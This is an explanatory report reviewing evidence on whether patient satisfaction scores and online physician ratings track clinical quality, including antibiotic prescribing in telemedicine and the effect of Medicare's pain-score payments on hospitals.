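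A count like this gives a trivial association the same weight as a large one, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no association. Doyle and colleagues' best evidence concerns whether patients follow medical advice. In one analysis they cite, 125 of 127 studies linked good communication by doctors with better adherence, and the odds of adherence were 1.62 times higher when doctors had received communication training. This suggests that a good experience could improve health by making patients more likely to follow their treatment.

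More recent evidence on safety is weaker. King, Ainley and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety*, reviewed 30 studies of hospital and specialist care. Seven found consistent positive associations, six found none, and 17 had mixed results. No study found that worse experience was associated with better safety. None of the studies was a randomised trial, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. All of the reviewers work for a charity that runs patient surveys, which makes their cautious conclusion more credible.

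Some of the positive results in that review probably arose because patients can notice some failures of care and give lower ratings when they are harmed. In one study, patients who suffered an adverse event in hospital gave lower scores to their doctors, nurses and overall care.

Addo, Mykletun and Olsen (2026), in *Towards a Quality Care Climate Perspective*, reached a more favourable conclusion, finding mainly positive results in all 61 of the hospital studies they reviewed that compared patients' experiences with outcomes. But they counted satisfaction as an outcome, along with patients' opinions of safety and service, so some of these results only compare patients' opinions with other patient opinions.

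Sacks and colleagues (2015) studied 103,866 Medicare patients who had surgery at 180 hospitals between 2004 and 2008, and grouped the hospitals by their HCAHPS patient survey scores. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the best-rated quarter of hospitals had fewer deaths within 30 days, fewer deaths following complications and fewer minor complications. These hospitals did no better on major complications or readmissions. Attentive nursing might explain this pattern, if nurses who respond quickly to patients also notice sooner when one is deteriorating.

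Other surgical studies have produced conflicting results. Tsai and colleagues (2015) compared 2,953 hospitals and found better surgical quality at those with better ratings, according to a summary by ECRI, a patient-safety organisation. Lyu, Makary and colleagues (2013) concluded that little evidence supported using satisfaction to predict surgical quality. Makary told KFF Health News, in *Patient Satisfaction May Not Be A Good Indicator Of Surgical Quality*, that patients would assume the hospital with the best lobby and parking also had the best heart surgery. However, the 2013 study compared only 31 hospitals and could easily have missed a modest association.

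*Relationship between surgical oncologic outcomes* (2015) found that satisfaction scores were poor predictors of how cancer patients fared after surgery. The other quality measures it tested, including hospitals' death rates for heart attacks and pneumonia, were also poor predictors. A hospital can be good at one thing and mediocre at another, so measures other than ratings can also be weakly linked to a particular outcome.

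*Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared survey scores with safety grades from the Leapfrog Group at 1,390 American hospitals. Average scores fell steadily from hospitals graded A to those graded F. Scores for doctors' communication followed the same pattern, but when the researchers put all ten survey scores into one model, higher scores for doctors' communication were associated with lower odds of an A. The researchers warned against taking this reversal at face value because the ten scores overlap heavily. The 2019 mortality result needs similar caution because it also depends on what its researchers adjusted for.

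### How patients and hospitals can give different answers

Satisfied patients could be more likely to die than other patients even if better-rated hospitals have lower death rates. Suppose two hospitals treat 1,000 patients each. At the first, 700 patients are satisfied, and 3% of them die, compared with 2% of the rest. At the second, 400 are satisfied, and the death rates are 6% and 4%. Satisfied patients die more often within each hospital, perhaps because staff spend more time with the sickest. But the first hospital, where more patients are satisfied, has 27 deaths and the second has 48.

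Comparing the hospitals would show that those with higher ratings have fewer deaths, but pooling all 2,000 patients would show that 4.1% of the satisfied patients died, compared with 3.3% of the others. Both results would be correct. The hospital comparison is more useful to someone choosing where to have an operation, provided the hospitals treat similar patients, but it cannot show that the patients who gave high ratings received safer care.

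The mortality studies also differed in the care they asked about and how long they followed patients. Fenton and colleagues used people's ratings of all their doctors over a year and followed deaths for several years. Sacks and colleagues used ratings of a single hospital stay and counted deaths within 30 days. Patients may give good ratings both to a doctor who prescribes too freely, which can harm their health, and to a nurse who answers the call button promptly, which can improve it.

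### Why these studies do not test rewards

Fenton and colleagues suggested that relaxing satisfaction incentives might free doctors to tell patients unwelcome truths, while King and colleagues concluded that efforts to improve patients' experience are compatible with efforts to improve safety. But the studies on both sides examine whether higher ratings go with better health. None of them compares what doctors do with and without a reward for ratings.

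Fenton's patients answered a government household survey, so their answers could not earn any doctor a bonus. Sacks's data end in 2008, five years before Medicare's value-based purchasing began in 2013, according to Trinh, Fortier and Kain (2019) in *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*. Trinh and colleagues also note that studies of satisfaction and health are observational because researchers cannot ethically assign patients to be dissatisfied. Researchers could, however, randomly assign hospitals or doctors to receive a bonus for ratings and then measure their patients' health.

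Jerant and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of incentives when they compared 2000–2005 with 2006–2015, a decade in which Medicare began to pay for survey scores. They found no detectable change in the association between satisfaction and death. This is weak evidence against the idea that rewards had made pleasing patients more dangerous, because the comparison did not separate patients by whether their doctors faced such rewards.

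## Online physician ratings compared with clinical performance

Many Americans look up a doctor's online ratings before making an appointment. In a survey cited in *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* (Okike, Peter-Bibb and colleagues, 2016), 35% of people had looked up ratings in the past year, and about a third of those had chosen a doctor because the ratings were good. *Coverage, Traits, and Geographic Distribution of Online Surgeon Reviews* (2026) found patient ratings on at least one of three websites for 79% of 201,154 American surgeons.

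Online physician ratings are cruder than hospital surveys such as HCAHPS, which sample patients at random. Yelp, Healthgrades, Vitals and RateMDs rely on whoever chooses to write a review, and they can't easily check that the reviewer was a patient.

### Heart surgeons

Heart surgery is a good test of online ratings because several states publish each surgeon's death rate. Okike and colleagues found ratings for 590 of 614 surgeons in five states. They compared each surgeon's average rating with the share of patients who died within 30 days of a coronary bypass, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The correlation was −0.06, so better-rated surgeons had very slightly lower death rates, but chance could easily produce a correlation that small. The quarter of surgeons with the lowest death rates and the quarter with the highest both averaged 4.4 stars.

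With 590 surgeons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.02, which rules out a strong link but not a weak one. Death rates also vary by chance. A surgeon whose patients each have a 1.7% risk of dying, about the average in this study, has an 18% chance of having no deaths in 100 operations and a 24% chance of having three or more.

Lu and Rui (2018), in *Can We Trust Online Physician Ratings?*, studied the same operation in Florida and reached a more favourable conclusion. Using RateMDs and hospital records from 2013, they found that patients of surgeons with fewer than four stars died in hospital at a significantly higher rate than patients of surgeons with four or more stars or no rating. They focused on patients who arrived through the emergency department, who have less chance to choose their surgeon.

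In an earlier version of their paper, Lu and Rui (2014) found that patients of five-star surgeons died more often than other patients. Once their model allowed for sicker patients choosing better-rated surgeons, it showed that patients of five-star surgeons died less often. This explanation is plausible, but the favourable finding depends on how well the model describes patients' choices.

The Florida ratings were also sparse. According to KevinMD's *Can flawed doctor ratings harm patients* (2016), a critical article on a medical blog, only 21% of the state's heart surgeons had ratings in the earlier version, with an average of 1.9 ratings each over nine years. If bereaved families wrote some of the bad reviews, low ratings may partly result from the deaths they seem to predict.

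### Care that patients cannot easily judge

*Online physician ratings fail to predict actual performance on measures of quality* (Daskivich, Houman and colleagues, 2017) compared the ratings of 78 specialists on five websites with scores for their clinical performance. The scores covered readmissions, length of stay, cost, and whether the doctor avoided unnecessary tests and treatments. The regression coefficients ranged from −0.04 to 0.04, and none was significant. The ratings also did not predict primary care doctors' opinions of the specialists (−0.01 to 0.3) or administrators' opinions of them (−0.2 to 0.1).

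Among specialists in the bottom quarter for performance, between 5% and 32% were also in the bottom quarter for ratings, depending on the website. Chance alone would put about 25% there. The study included only 78 doctors, so a simple correlation would have to reach about 0.22 to be statistically significant, and the study could have missed a modest link. *Online physician ratings don't correlate with quality of care*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports on a larger study that compared 1,299 doctors' ratings on eight websites with measures of clinical quality and also found no correlation.

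Evidence is mixed on whether patients and doctors think highly of the same physicians. *The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians* (McGrath, Priestley and colleagues, 2018) compared 1,142 doctors on a peer-reviewed list of "America's Top Doctors" with about 40,000 others. Patient ratings of the two groups were similar overall but differed in four specialties, including family medicine and pediatrics. In the 2026 survey of surgeons, those whose peers had named them a "Top Doctor" had higher median ratings. However, a peer's nomination is also an opinion, and the survey did not compare nominations or patient ratings with surgical outcomes.

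*Are Online Reviews of Physicians Reliable Indicators of Clinical Outcomes?* (Saifee, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) compared reviews on Vitals with North Texas hospital records for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung condition. The researchers found no clear relationship between a doctor's reviews and patients' risk of readmission or emergency visits. Their earlier paper, *Adherence to Clinical Guidelines, Electronic Health Record Use, and Online Reviews* (2019), found no significant relationship between reviews and doctors' adherence to clinical guidelines.

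The researchers explain both results with the concept of a credence good. Indranil Bardhan, one of them, says in Texas McCombs' *Picking a Physician?* that a patient who has had knee surgery knows whether the knee still hurts, but a chronic disease has no such endpoint. Patients therefore judge the doctor's manner or the cleanliness of the office.

This may explain why Saifee's results differ from Lu and Rui's, but it doesn't fit all the evidence. Death after surgery is a highly visible outcome, yet Okike and colleagues found no significant link between it and ratings. The largest study found small links between ratings and care that patients are poorly placed to judge.

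### Ratings on Yelp

That study is by the economist Yiwei Chen. Chen (2018), in *User-Generated Physician Ratings*, matched 36,787 doctors on Yelp with national records, including Medicare claims. For primary care doctors, the differences associated with moving from one star to five were as follows:

| Measure | Average | Difference, five stars against one |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor has passed a voluntary board examination | 73% | +12 percentage points |
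| Eligible women who had a mammogram | 67% | +2.5 points |
| Diabetic patients who had an eye exam | 52% | +0.8 points |
| Patients with a preventable hospital admission that year | 4% | −0.35 points |

All of these differences favour the better-rated doctors and are statistically significant, but most are tiny. For every 1,000 patients, a five-star doctor would have three or four fewer preventable admissions a year than a one-star doctor, and few patients choose between doctors whose ratings are that far apart.

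Chen's draft describes the correlations as small but meaningful. A later summary of the research, *How Online Reviews Influence Doctor Selection* (Chen and Lee, 2023), describes reviews as "highly correlated" with clinical quality, which the 2018 figures do not support. The link with board certification converts roughly to a correlation of about 0.07. This is close in size to the −0.06 for heart surgeons, where the minus sign also means that better-rated doctors did better. Chen could detect such a small link because the calculation included 8,755 doctors instead of 590.

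Differences between patients may explain some of the remaining gap. Chen adjusted for patients' age, sex, race, area and earlier health, but better-educated patients might both seek out well-liked doctors and be more likely to have mammograms. This objection applies less to comparisons between ratings and doctors' qualifications.

In *The Relationship between Internet Patient Satisfaction Ratings and COVID-19 Outcomes*, Stanley, Hensley and colleagues (2023) used a model to predict that average ratings 0.3 stars higher would have gone with a 17% lower death rate among infected Americans. But they compared 89 localities, using ratings from 2014, so the study cannot show whether better-rated doctors saved more patients. Places with higher ratings also had fewer infections, which doctors had little control over. This suggests that the places differed in other ways.

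### Averages built on a handful of reviews

The heart surgeons had a median of four reviews each, and the doctors on Yelp had an average of 5.3. Suppose Dr Clark satisfies 80% of her patients, and that satisfied patients give five stars and the others give one. With thousands of reviews her average would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 stars. With four reviews, it depends heavily on luck:

| Dr Clark's average | Probability |
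|---|---|
| 5 stars | 41% |
| 4 stars | 41% |
| 3 stars | 15% |
| 2 stars or fewer | 3% |

If Dr Davis satisfies 70% of his patients, his true average is 3.8. With four reviews each, Dr Clark has the higher average rating 47% of the time, Dr Davis has the higher one 22% of the time, and they tie 31% of the time. With 100 reviews each, Dr Davis would have the higher average only about 4% of the time.

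Ratings also cluster near the top of the scale, as they do on many commercial platforms. Of the 614 heart surgeons, 159 had a perfect five stars and another 324 had at least four. A patient cannot rank the 159 by their stars, and a single bad review can move a surgeon with few reviews a long way down the list.

*A Comparison of Online Physician Ratings and Internal Patient-Submitted Ratings* (Okike, Uhr and colleagues, 2019) compared the online ratings of 4,191 doctors at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, with Kaiser's own patient surveys, which averaged 119 responses per doctor. The correlation rose with the number of online reviews, from 0.18 for doctors with one to four reviews to 0.32 for five to nine, 0.35 for 10 to 14, and 0.42 for 15 or more.

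Random error alone could produce much of that rise. Suppose doctors' true averages have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.5 stars, and reviews of the same doctor have one of 1.6 stars, as Dr Clark's do. The reliability of an average of n reviews is then

0.5² / (0.5² + 1.6²/n)

A physician's online rating has a reliability of 0.16 with two reviews and 0.71 with 25. Kaiser's own scores have a reliability of about 0.8, judging by their spread and the number of responses. If the true correlation between the two ratings were 0.5, the observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.16 × 0.8) = 0.18 with two online reviews and 0.38 with 25.

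The same problem affects the comparison with surgeons' death rates. In this example, an average of four reviews has a reliability of 0.28. If the death rates had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of −0.3 would appear as −0.11, which is within the confidence interval for the heart surgeons. So website ratings may be almost useless for judging a surgeon's death rate, even if a survey of all the surgeon's patients would be useful.

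### Who writes the reviews

More reviews reduce random error, but they do not correct for bias in who writes them. Suppose a doctor satisfies 900 of 1,000 patients. If 2% of the satisfied patients and 8% of the other 100 post a review, the doctor will have 18 good reviews and eight bad ones. The doctor will appear to disappoint 31% of patients instead of 10%, and at these rates the figure will stay at 31% however many patients the doctor treats.

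The Kaiser data contain a hint of such selection. Online, 15.9% of doctors with at least 20 years in practice had a low overall rating, compared with 11.5% of those with ten years or fewer. In Kaiser's own surveys, the share of doctors with low ratings was almost the same in both groups. Okike and colleagues suggest that younger people write more online reviews and may prefer younger doctors. Kaiser's surveys are also subject to selection, since only about 18% of the patients who received one replied.

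### Uninformative or misleading

The studies mostly suggest that online ratings carry little information, so a patient who follows them does about as well as one who picks a doctor at random, rather than worse. Once researchers allowed for how ill patients were, none of the comparisons of ratings with clinical outcomes showed that better-rated doctors gave clearly worse care, and the Florida and Yelp studies found that they gave somewhat better care. For a patient choosing between two otherwise similar doctors, a higher rating is a weak reason to prefer one, and the number of reviews matters as much as the average.

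An uninformative rating can still steer patients away from a doctor whom other patients like. At Kaiser, 929 doctors had a low rating on at least one website, typically based on a single review, but 81% of them had good scores in Kaiser's own patient surveys.

### What doctors do once they have a rating

Online ratings also create an incentive, because they attract or deter patients. Chen estimated its size using the fact that some doctors happen to get reviewers who also rate restaurants harshly. One extra star raised a doctor's annual Medicare revenue by about 1.9% and the number of patients by about 1.2%.

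Chen then compared primary care doctors who got their first Yelp rating with others who got theirs later. Chen included only patients the doctors already had, to avoid counting new patients attracted by the rating. After the first rating, spending on outpatient care rose by about $9 per primary care visit, or 1%, including about $2 more on laboratory tests and scans. Opioid prescribing, emergency visits and patients' overall health did not change detectably. Chen treats the result as suggestive because it assumes that the timing of a first review is unrelated to changes in how the doctor practises.

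A stronger form of publicity seems to have improved care in one health system. Eyring (2020), in *Disclosing Physician Ratings*, found that after the system began to publish patients' ratings of its doctors, both the ratings and unpublished objective measures of quality rose. Eyring attributes both improvements to doctors spending more time with patients. But doctors who receive star ratings after telemedicine visits may have quicker ways to please a patient, such as writing a prescription.

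## Visit records linking antibiotics and granted requests to higher ratings

Records of individual visits can show what a patient asked for, what the doctor did, and how the patient then rated the doctor. They are better than death rates for testing whether doctors earn good ratings by giving patients what they want.

In *Association of Clinician Denial of Patient Requests With Patient Satisfaction*, Jerant, Fenton and colleagues (2018) studied 1,319 family-medicine visits in which patients made 1,691 requests. The doctors granted 85% of them. Patients whose doctor refused a referral rated the doctor about 20 percentile points lower than patients whose doctor agreed to one. The difference was 11 points for pain medication, and refusing antibiotics made no significant difference.

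These drops apply to single visits, so a doctor who refused a referral at one visit in ten would lose only about two points on average. The study could also have missed a moderate effect from refusing antibiotics, because doctors refused only about 250 requests of all kinds, and only some of those were for antibiotics. Much larger studies of telemedicine did find such an effect.

### Antibiotics and five-star ratings in telemedicine

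*Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction* (Martinez, Rood and colleagues, 2018) analysed 8,437 visits to an American service. Of the factors examined, an antibiotic prescription was the most strongly associated with a high rating, according to KETR's *Patients Give Doctors High Marks For Prescribing Antibiotics For Common Sniffles* (2018). *Patient satisfaction and antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections by telemedicine* (Foster, Martinez and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in 12,842 visits by children and teenagers, whose parents gave the ratings.

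In *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024) studied 47,695 rated visits by adults with bronchitis or an upper respiratory infection such as a cold. The telemedicine company, Included Health, trains its clinicians in antibiotic stewardship, which means prescribing antibiotics only when they are likely to help. The training includes role-play on how to explain to patients that they don't need an antibiotic.

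| Study | Visits ending in an antibiotic | Five stars with no prescription | Five stars with another drug | Five stars with an antibiotic | Antibiotics per extra five-star rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez and colleagues | 66% | 72.5% | 86% | 90.9% | 5 |
| Foster and colleagues | 55% | 80.8% | 88.9% | 93.4% | 8 |
| Kambam and colleagues | 14.8% | 92.4% | 95.6% | 97.7% | 19 |

The figures in the last column hold only if the antibiotic caused the higher rating. In that case, a doctor at Included Health would gain one more five-star rating for every 19 patients prescribed antibiotics instead of nothing.

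The gap is smallest at Included Health partly because nearly everyone there gives five stars. In all three studies, patients who got an antibiotic were about a third as likely to give fewer than five stars as patients who got no prescription. After adjustment for diagnosis and other differences, the odds ratio for a five-star rating was 2.56 at Included Health, compared with 3.38 in the study of children. Kambam and colleagues suggest the training may explain why the link they found was weaker than in earlier research, but they did not compare trained and untrained clinicians at the same company.

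They also question whether such small differences mean anything when over 95% of visits earn five stars. The counts in their paper give an average of 4.83 stars for visits with no prescription and 4.97 for visits with an antibiotic. That gap could matter to a doctor. Martinez told KETR that patients on the platform in the 2018 study often distinguish between doctors with 4.7 and 4.9 stars. Visits that ended with another drug, such as a nasal spray or cough medicine, averaged 4.93. If the prescriptions cause these differences, a doctor can get about three-quarters of the rating increase by prescribing another drug instead of an antibiotic.

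In the study of children, paediatricians' odds of prescribing an antibiotic were less than half those of other doctors, yet their odds of a five-star rating were 50% higher, according to CIDRAP News' *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019). They may have had more practice at reassuring parents. Their results suggest that doctors can earn high ratings without prescribing antibiotics freely.

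### The harm of an unnecessary antibiotic

Most respiratory infections are viral, and antibiotics work only against bacteria. Rita Mangione-Smith, a paediatrician not involved in the research, told KETR that the doctors in Martinez's study prescribed antibiotics about twice as often as they should have. That would mean roughly 2,800 needless prescriptions in 8,437 visits.

Some patients who take an unnecessary antibiotic get side effects such as severe diarrhoea. Overuse also helps resistant bacteria spread, which makes later infections harder to treat. *Effects of patient beliefs regarding the need for antibiotics and prescribing outcomes* (Cziner, Park and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that resistant infections kill at least 35,000 Americans a year and that about a third of antibiotic prescriptions outside hospitals may be unnecessary. Much of this harm falls on people other than the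 patient, so even a patient who could judge the treatment perfectly might give the doctor the top rating.

Patients usually can't judge whether an antibiotic helped, because most colds clear up anyway and patients may credit the drug. In a Chinese study, *Help-seeking and antibiotic prescribing for acute cough*, the odds of being satisfied were 2.8 times as high for patients who got antibiotics as for those who didn't. Patients who got antibiotics reported recovering in 6.1 days on average, compared with 8.3 days for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. At Included Health, patients rated the clinician immediately after the visit, before the drug could have had any effect.

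### Studies of care in person

Ashworth, White and colleagues (2016) compared about 7,800 English general practices in *Antibiotic prescribing and patient satisfaction in primary care in England*. According to MDDUS's *Patient satisfaction ratings linked to antibiotic prescribing* (2015), antibiotic volume predicted overall satisfaction better than any of the 12 other prescribing measures the researchers tested. A practice that prescribed 25% fewer antibiotics could expect satisfaction scores only 0.5% to 1% lower, but it would fall three to six percentile places in the national ranking. Ashworth told Pulse Today, a magazine for general practitioners, that practices' scores are close together, so a small drop puts a practice below many others.

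The English study compared practices, so it can't show that the patients who went without antibiotics gave the lower scores. A practice where appointments are easy to get might please its patients and also see more of them while they have a cold, which would raise its prescribing.

*Low-Value Antibiotic Prescribing and Clinical Factors Influencing Patient Satisfaction* (Sharp et al., 2017) avoided this problem by linking each patient's survey to that patient's visit. It covered 5,169 sinusitis visits at Kaiser Permanente in Southern California, which paid doctors a small monthly bonus for scores of 9 or more out of 10 and considered the scores in promotion decisions. Patients gave such a score after 79.5% of visits with an antibiotic and 75.4% of visits without one. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.24 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.55), so the link was weak and barely significant. High scores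 were more strongly linked to seeing one's own doctor rather than an unfamiliar one, with an odds ratio of 2.06.

### Why the results differ

The Kaiser data don't support one possible explanation for the weaker results there and in family medicine, that patients trust a doctor they know even when that doctor refuses them a drug. Kaiser patients rated their own doctors higher, but antibiotics were not less strongly linked to ratings in those visits. The odds ratio for antibiotics was 1.59 among patients who saw their own doctor and 1.15 among those who saw someone else. Neither was statistically significant, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. *Patient and Provider Perspectives on Pediatric Telemedicine During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that antibiotics made no difference to parents' satisfaction with their children's usual practices, but only two of its telemedicine visits involved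 an antibiotic.

A long-standing relationship may still affect what doctors prescribe. Wittman, Hoberman and colleagues (2024) studied 27,686 children in *Antibiotic Receipt for Pediatric Telemedicine Visits With Primary Care vs Direct-to-Consumer Vendors*. Children who had a remote visit with their own practice were less likely to get antibiotics than those who used a commercial service, and less likely to get a diagnosis that justifies antibiotics. Doctors at the commercial services may have seen different illnesses, or chosen diagnoses to fit the prescriptions they wanted to write. The Included Health study could not detect whether doctors chose diagnoses this way, because it left out conditions such as sinusitis for which antibiotics are sometimes appropriate.

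Appointment length is another possible explanation, because a doctor with more time can explain why an antibiotic would not help. In the study of children, when the doctor did not prescribe an antibiotic, the odds of a five-star rating rose by 3% for each extra six seconds. At that rate, about four extra minutes would be associated with the same increase in the odds as an antibiotic. At Included Health, the odds rose by 3% for each extra minute, so the same comparison gives about half an hour of extra time, in visits that averaged nine minutes. The two estimates differ too much for doctors to use them to judge how much explanation is enough.

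A doctor on a video call can't look into a child's ear or take a throat swab, and may have to send the family to a clinic. Some of the low ratings for visits without a prescription may come from people annoyed at having to make a second appointment. The records don't separate referrals to a clinic from visits in which the doctor gave reassurance and advice.

The visit records also don't show which patients wanted an antibiotic. Cziner and colleagues asked about this in questionnaires from 2,710 visits to urgent-care clinics. Among adults who had expected to need an antibiotic, those who got one were more satisfied than those who didn't. Among adults with low expectations, getting one made no difference. The clinics asked about expectations after the visit, when the doctor's decision could have influenced the answers. But in *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions,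 Management and Outcome*, a study of patients with coughs in several countries, going without an antibiotic was also associated with lower satisfaction only among patients who had hoped for one.

This makes the family-medicine result more puzzling, because every patient whose doctor refused an antibiotic had asked for one. The effect on ratings should have been larger than in telemedicine, where many patients who got nothing may have wanted nothing. The family-medicine study more likely found no effect because there were few refusals than because patients didn't mind being refused.

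### Whether doctors prescribe for the rating

None of these studies shows that doctors prescribe antibiotics to get better ratings. Doctors may prescribe because they are unsure of the diagnosis, want to help someone who feels miserable, or are in a hurry. KETR reports that a companion study of the telemedicine service found visits were about 20 seconds shorter when doctors prescribed an antibiotic. That saves only about three minutes a day, but doctors may notice the awkwardness of refusing more than the extra time.

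Ratings could increase antibiotic use even if doctors ignored them. Individual doctors in Martinez's study prescribed antibiotics at between 19% and 90% of visits, and those who prescribed more tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.41), according to NEJM's *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores, Rewarding Bad Medical Practice* (2018). Many telemedicine services let patients choose their doctor, so a patient who chooses the highest-rated one is more likely to get a doctor who prescribes antibiotics often.

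Some doctors say that ratings influence them. Kaiser doctors in *Integrating qualitative research methods into care improvement efforts* described patients' expectations, and the pressure to meet them, as the most important non-clinical reason for prescribing antibiotics, and connected their prescribing with their satisfaction ratings. One said that working people who pay $50 for a visit are angry when they leave with advice about rinsing their sinuses. *One size does not fit all* reports a survey of 29 clinicians, 72% of whom agreed that their patients would be dissatisfied without antibiotics. Both groups were small, and doctors may find it easier to blame patients or surveys than their own habits.

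Doctors may also be trying to prevent dissatisfaction that would not occur. In the cough study, whether the clinician thought the patient wanted an antibiotic predicted prescribing far more strongly (odds ratio 12.2) than whether the patient hoped for one (2.5). Clinicians were hardly better than chance at telling which patients were satisfied. They agreed with the patient 89% of the time, but only because 95% of patients were satisfied and clinicians assumed that nearly all of them were.

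A proper test of whether doctors prescribe to raise their ratings would change how much ratings matter to them and then measure what they prescribe. The two closest studies examined newly published ratings, but neither looked at antibiotics for colds. Chen found only a slight rise in tests and scans. In Eyring's study, the University of Utah's health system began publishing ratings in December 2012 for doctors who had at least 30 of them in the previous year. Compared with colleagues whose ratings stayed private, these doctors spent about 25% more time with each patient, and their performance on measures such as hospital-acquired infections and readmissions improved by about 37%. They had a financial reason to seek high ratings, because patients moved towards higher-rated doctors, whose pay rose by about 12% as a result.

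The Utah doctors found the extra time partly by handing clerical work to others, which may be harder for a telemedicine doctor with a queue of nine-minute calls. Martinez's team proposed leaving visits for respiratory infections out of doctors' ratings. A company could do this for a randomly chosen half of its doctors and see whether they prescribed fewer antibiotics than the other half.

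## Paying hospitals for survey scores, and the dispute over pain questions and opioids

Since October 2012, Medicare has paid hospitals partly according to how their patients rate them. Many doctors came to believe this worsened the opioid epidemic. A hospital could lose money if patients said their pain was badly controlled, and opioids such as oxycodone control pain quickly. Medicare eventually took its pain questions out of the payment formula and later off the survey, though it said nobody had shown such an effect.

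### How value-based purchasing works

Value-based purchasing redistributes money among hospitals at no net cost to Medicare. CMS first withholds a share of the base payment for every Medicare inpatient at about 3,000 hospitals (Norton, Li and colleagues, 2016, *Moneyball in Medicare*). The share was 1% in fiscal 2013, which began in October 2012, and rose by a quarter of a percentage point a year to 2% in fiscal 2017.

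CMS then gives each hospital points on each measure. A score below the national median earns no points, a score that matches the average of the top tenth of hospitals earns 10, and scores in between earn partial points. A hospital can also earn up to nine points by improving on its own earlier score, and CMS counts whichever is higher. Eight of the 26 measures in fiscal 2015 came from the HCAHPS survey. The others included death rates, infections and Medicare spending per patient.

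The eight survey measures, which CMS calls dimensions, were together worth up to 80 points. Another 20 points depended on the hospital's weakest dimension, and a hospital got all 20 only if every dimension was at or above the median.

Finally, CMS combines everything into a total score from 0 to 100 and pays the withheld money back in proportion to it. The figures in Norton's paper imply this formula for fiscal 2015:

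net change in base payments = 1.5% × (2.58 × score/100 − 1)

CMS chooses the factor, 2.58 in that year, so that total payouts equal the total withheld. It withheld $300,000 from a hospital with $20 million a year in base payments. The hospital got back $387,000 if it scored 50 and about $232,000 if it scored 30, and it broke even at about 39. Across the country, the results ranged from a loss of 1.24% to a gain of 2.09%. Each year's payments depend on patients the hospital treated about two years earlier.

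CMS's *HCAHPS and Hospital VBP* (2024) lists eight survey dimensions through fiscal 2026, six for fiscal 2027 to 2029, and nine in fiscal 2030. The current six are communication with nurses, communication with doctors, communication about medicines, discharge information, cleanliness and quietness, and the overall rating. None of the 13 questions behind them, listed in CMS's *Crosswalk of Updated HCAHPS Survey Questions to Person and Community Engagement Domain*, is about pain.

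The last column of the table is the withheld share multiplied by the survey's weight, divided by the number of dimensions. The figures from 2027 onwards assume that CMS keeps the withheld share at 2% and the survey's weight at 25%.

| Fiscal year | Share withheld | Survey's weight in the score | Dimensions | Pain included | One dimension's share of base payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1% | 30% | 8 | Yes | 0.038% |
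| 2014 | 1.25% | 30% | 8 | Yes | 0.047% |
| 2015 | 1.5% | 30% | 8 | Yes | 0.056% |
| 2016 | 1.75% | 25% | 8 | Yes | 0.055% |
| 2017 | 2% | 25% | 8 | Yes | 0.063% |
| 2018–2026 | 2% | 25% | 8 | No | 0.063% |
| 2027–2029 | 2% | 25% | 6 | No | 0.083% |
| 2030 | 2% | 25% | 9 | No | 0.056% |

### How much money depended on pain scores

In fiscal 2015 the pain dimension made up 3.75% of the total score, an eighth of the survey's 30%. CMS withheld 1.5% of base payments that year, so pain accounted for about 0.056% of base payments, or $11,250 a year for a hospital with $20 million in base payments. *The HCAHPS Survey, Pain Management, and Opioid Misuse* (Tefera and Lehrman, 2016), by two CMS officials, uses the same calculation for fiscal 2016 and reports 0.055%.

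This method divides the money evenly among the measures, so it understates what an unusual hospital could gain. If the $20 million hospital had gone from no points for pain to all 10, its total score would have risen by three points and its payments by about $23,000. If pain had also been the only dimension keeping it from the 20 extra points, it could have gained up to another $46,000. But to gain the full $69,000 or so, it would have had to go from the worst pain score in the country to one of the best while doing well on everything else.

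Most hospitals had much less to gain. Norton and colleagues calculated what each hospital would earn by moving up one-tenth of the national ranking on a single measure. The median was under $5,000 a year for each survey measure, compared with about $20,000 for Medicare spending per patient. A few hospitals could have earned more than $100,000 by lowering their death rates for a single condition. A hospital manager who prescribed more opioids to earn a Medicare bonus would have taken a serious risk for very little money.

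### What the payments changed

The payments seem to have done little to improve patients' experience in general. Papanicolas, Figueroa and colleagues (2017), in *Patient hospital experience improved modestly, but no evidence Medicare incentives promoted meaningful gains*, followed 3,452 hospitals from 2008 to 2014. The 419 hospitals outside the programme were mostly small rural ones, along with 40 in Maryland, which has its own payment system.

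Before the payments began, the share of patients who rated their hospital 9 or 10 rose by 1.51 percentage points a year at hospitals in the programme and 1.28 points at the others. Afterwards, the yearly increase fell to 0.56 and 0.47 points. The slowdown was about the same in both groups, and the estimated effect of the payments was −0.14 points a year (95% confidence interval −0.56 to 0.30). The programme might have added as much as one point over three years, but there is no sign of this in the data.

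The researchers found the same for the other survey measures, including pain, except for cleanliness, where progress slowed slightly more at the hospitals that Medicare was paying to improve. Small rural hospitals are an imperfect comparison for large city ones, but the results held when the researchers compared only hospitals of similar size, location and ownership. Hospitals may also have started improving before the payments began, either because they knew the payments were coming or because CMS had been publishing their scores since 2008.

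Norton's team instead compared hospitals in the programme by how much they had to gain. From fiscal 2015 to 2016, those with more to gain from a better pain score improved it more. After the researchers allowed for each hospital's incentives on other measures, the pain score rose by 0.98 percentage points more for each extra point of total score at stake. This was the largest response among the eight survey dimensions, four of which also responded significantly. But hospitals typically had about half a point at stake, which would imply a rise of about half a percentage point in a pain score that averaged 70%.

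Even this small effect may not be real. Hospitals tended to have the most to gain from raising their pain scores after a poor result, and a poor result is often bad luck, so the score rises the next year without any effort. Luck can't fully explain the effect, though, because scores for communication with nurses did not show the same pattern.

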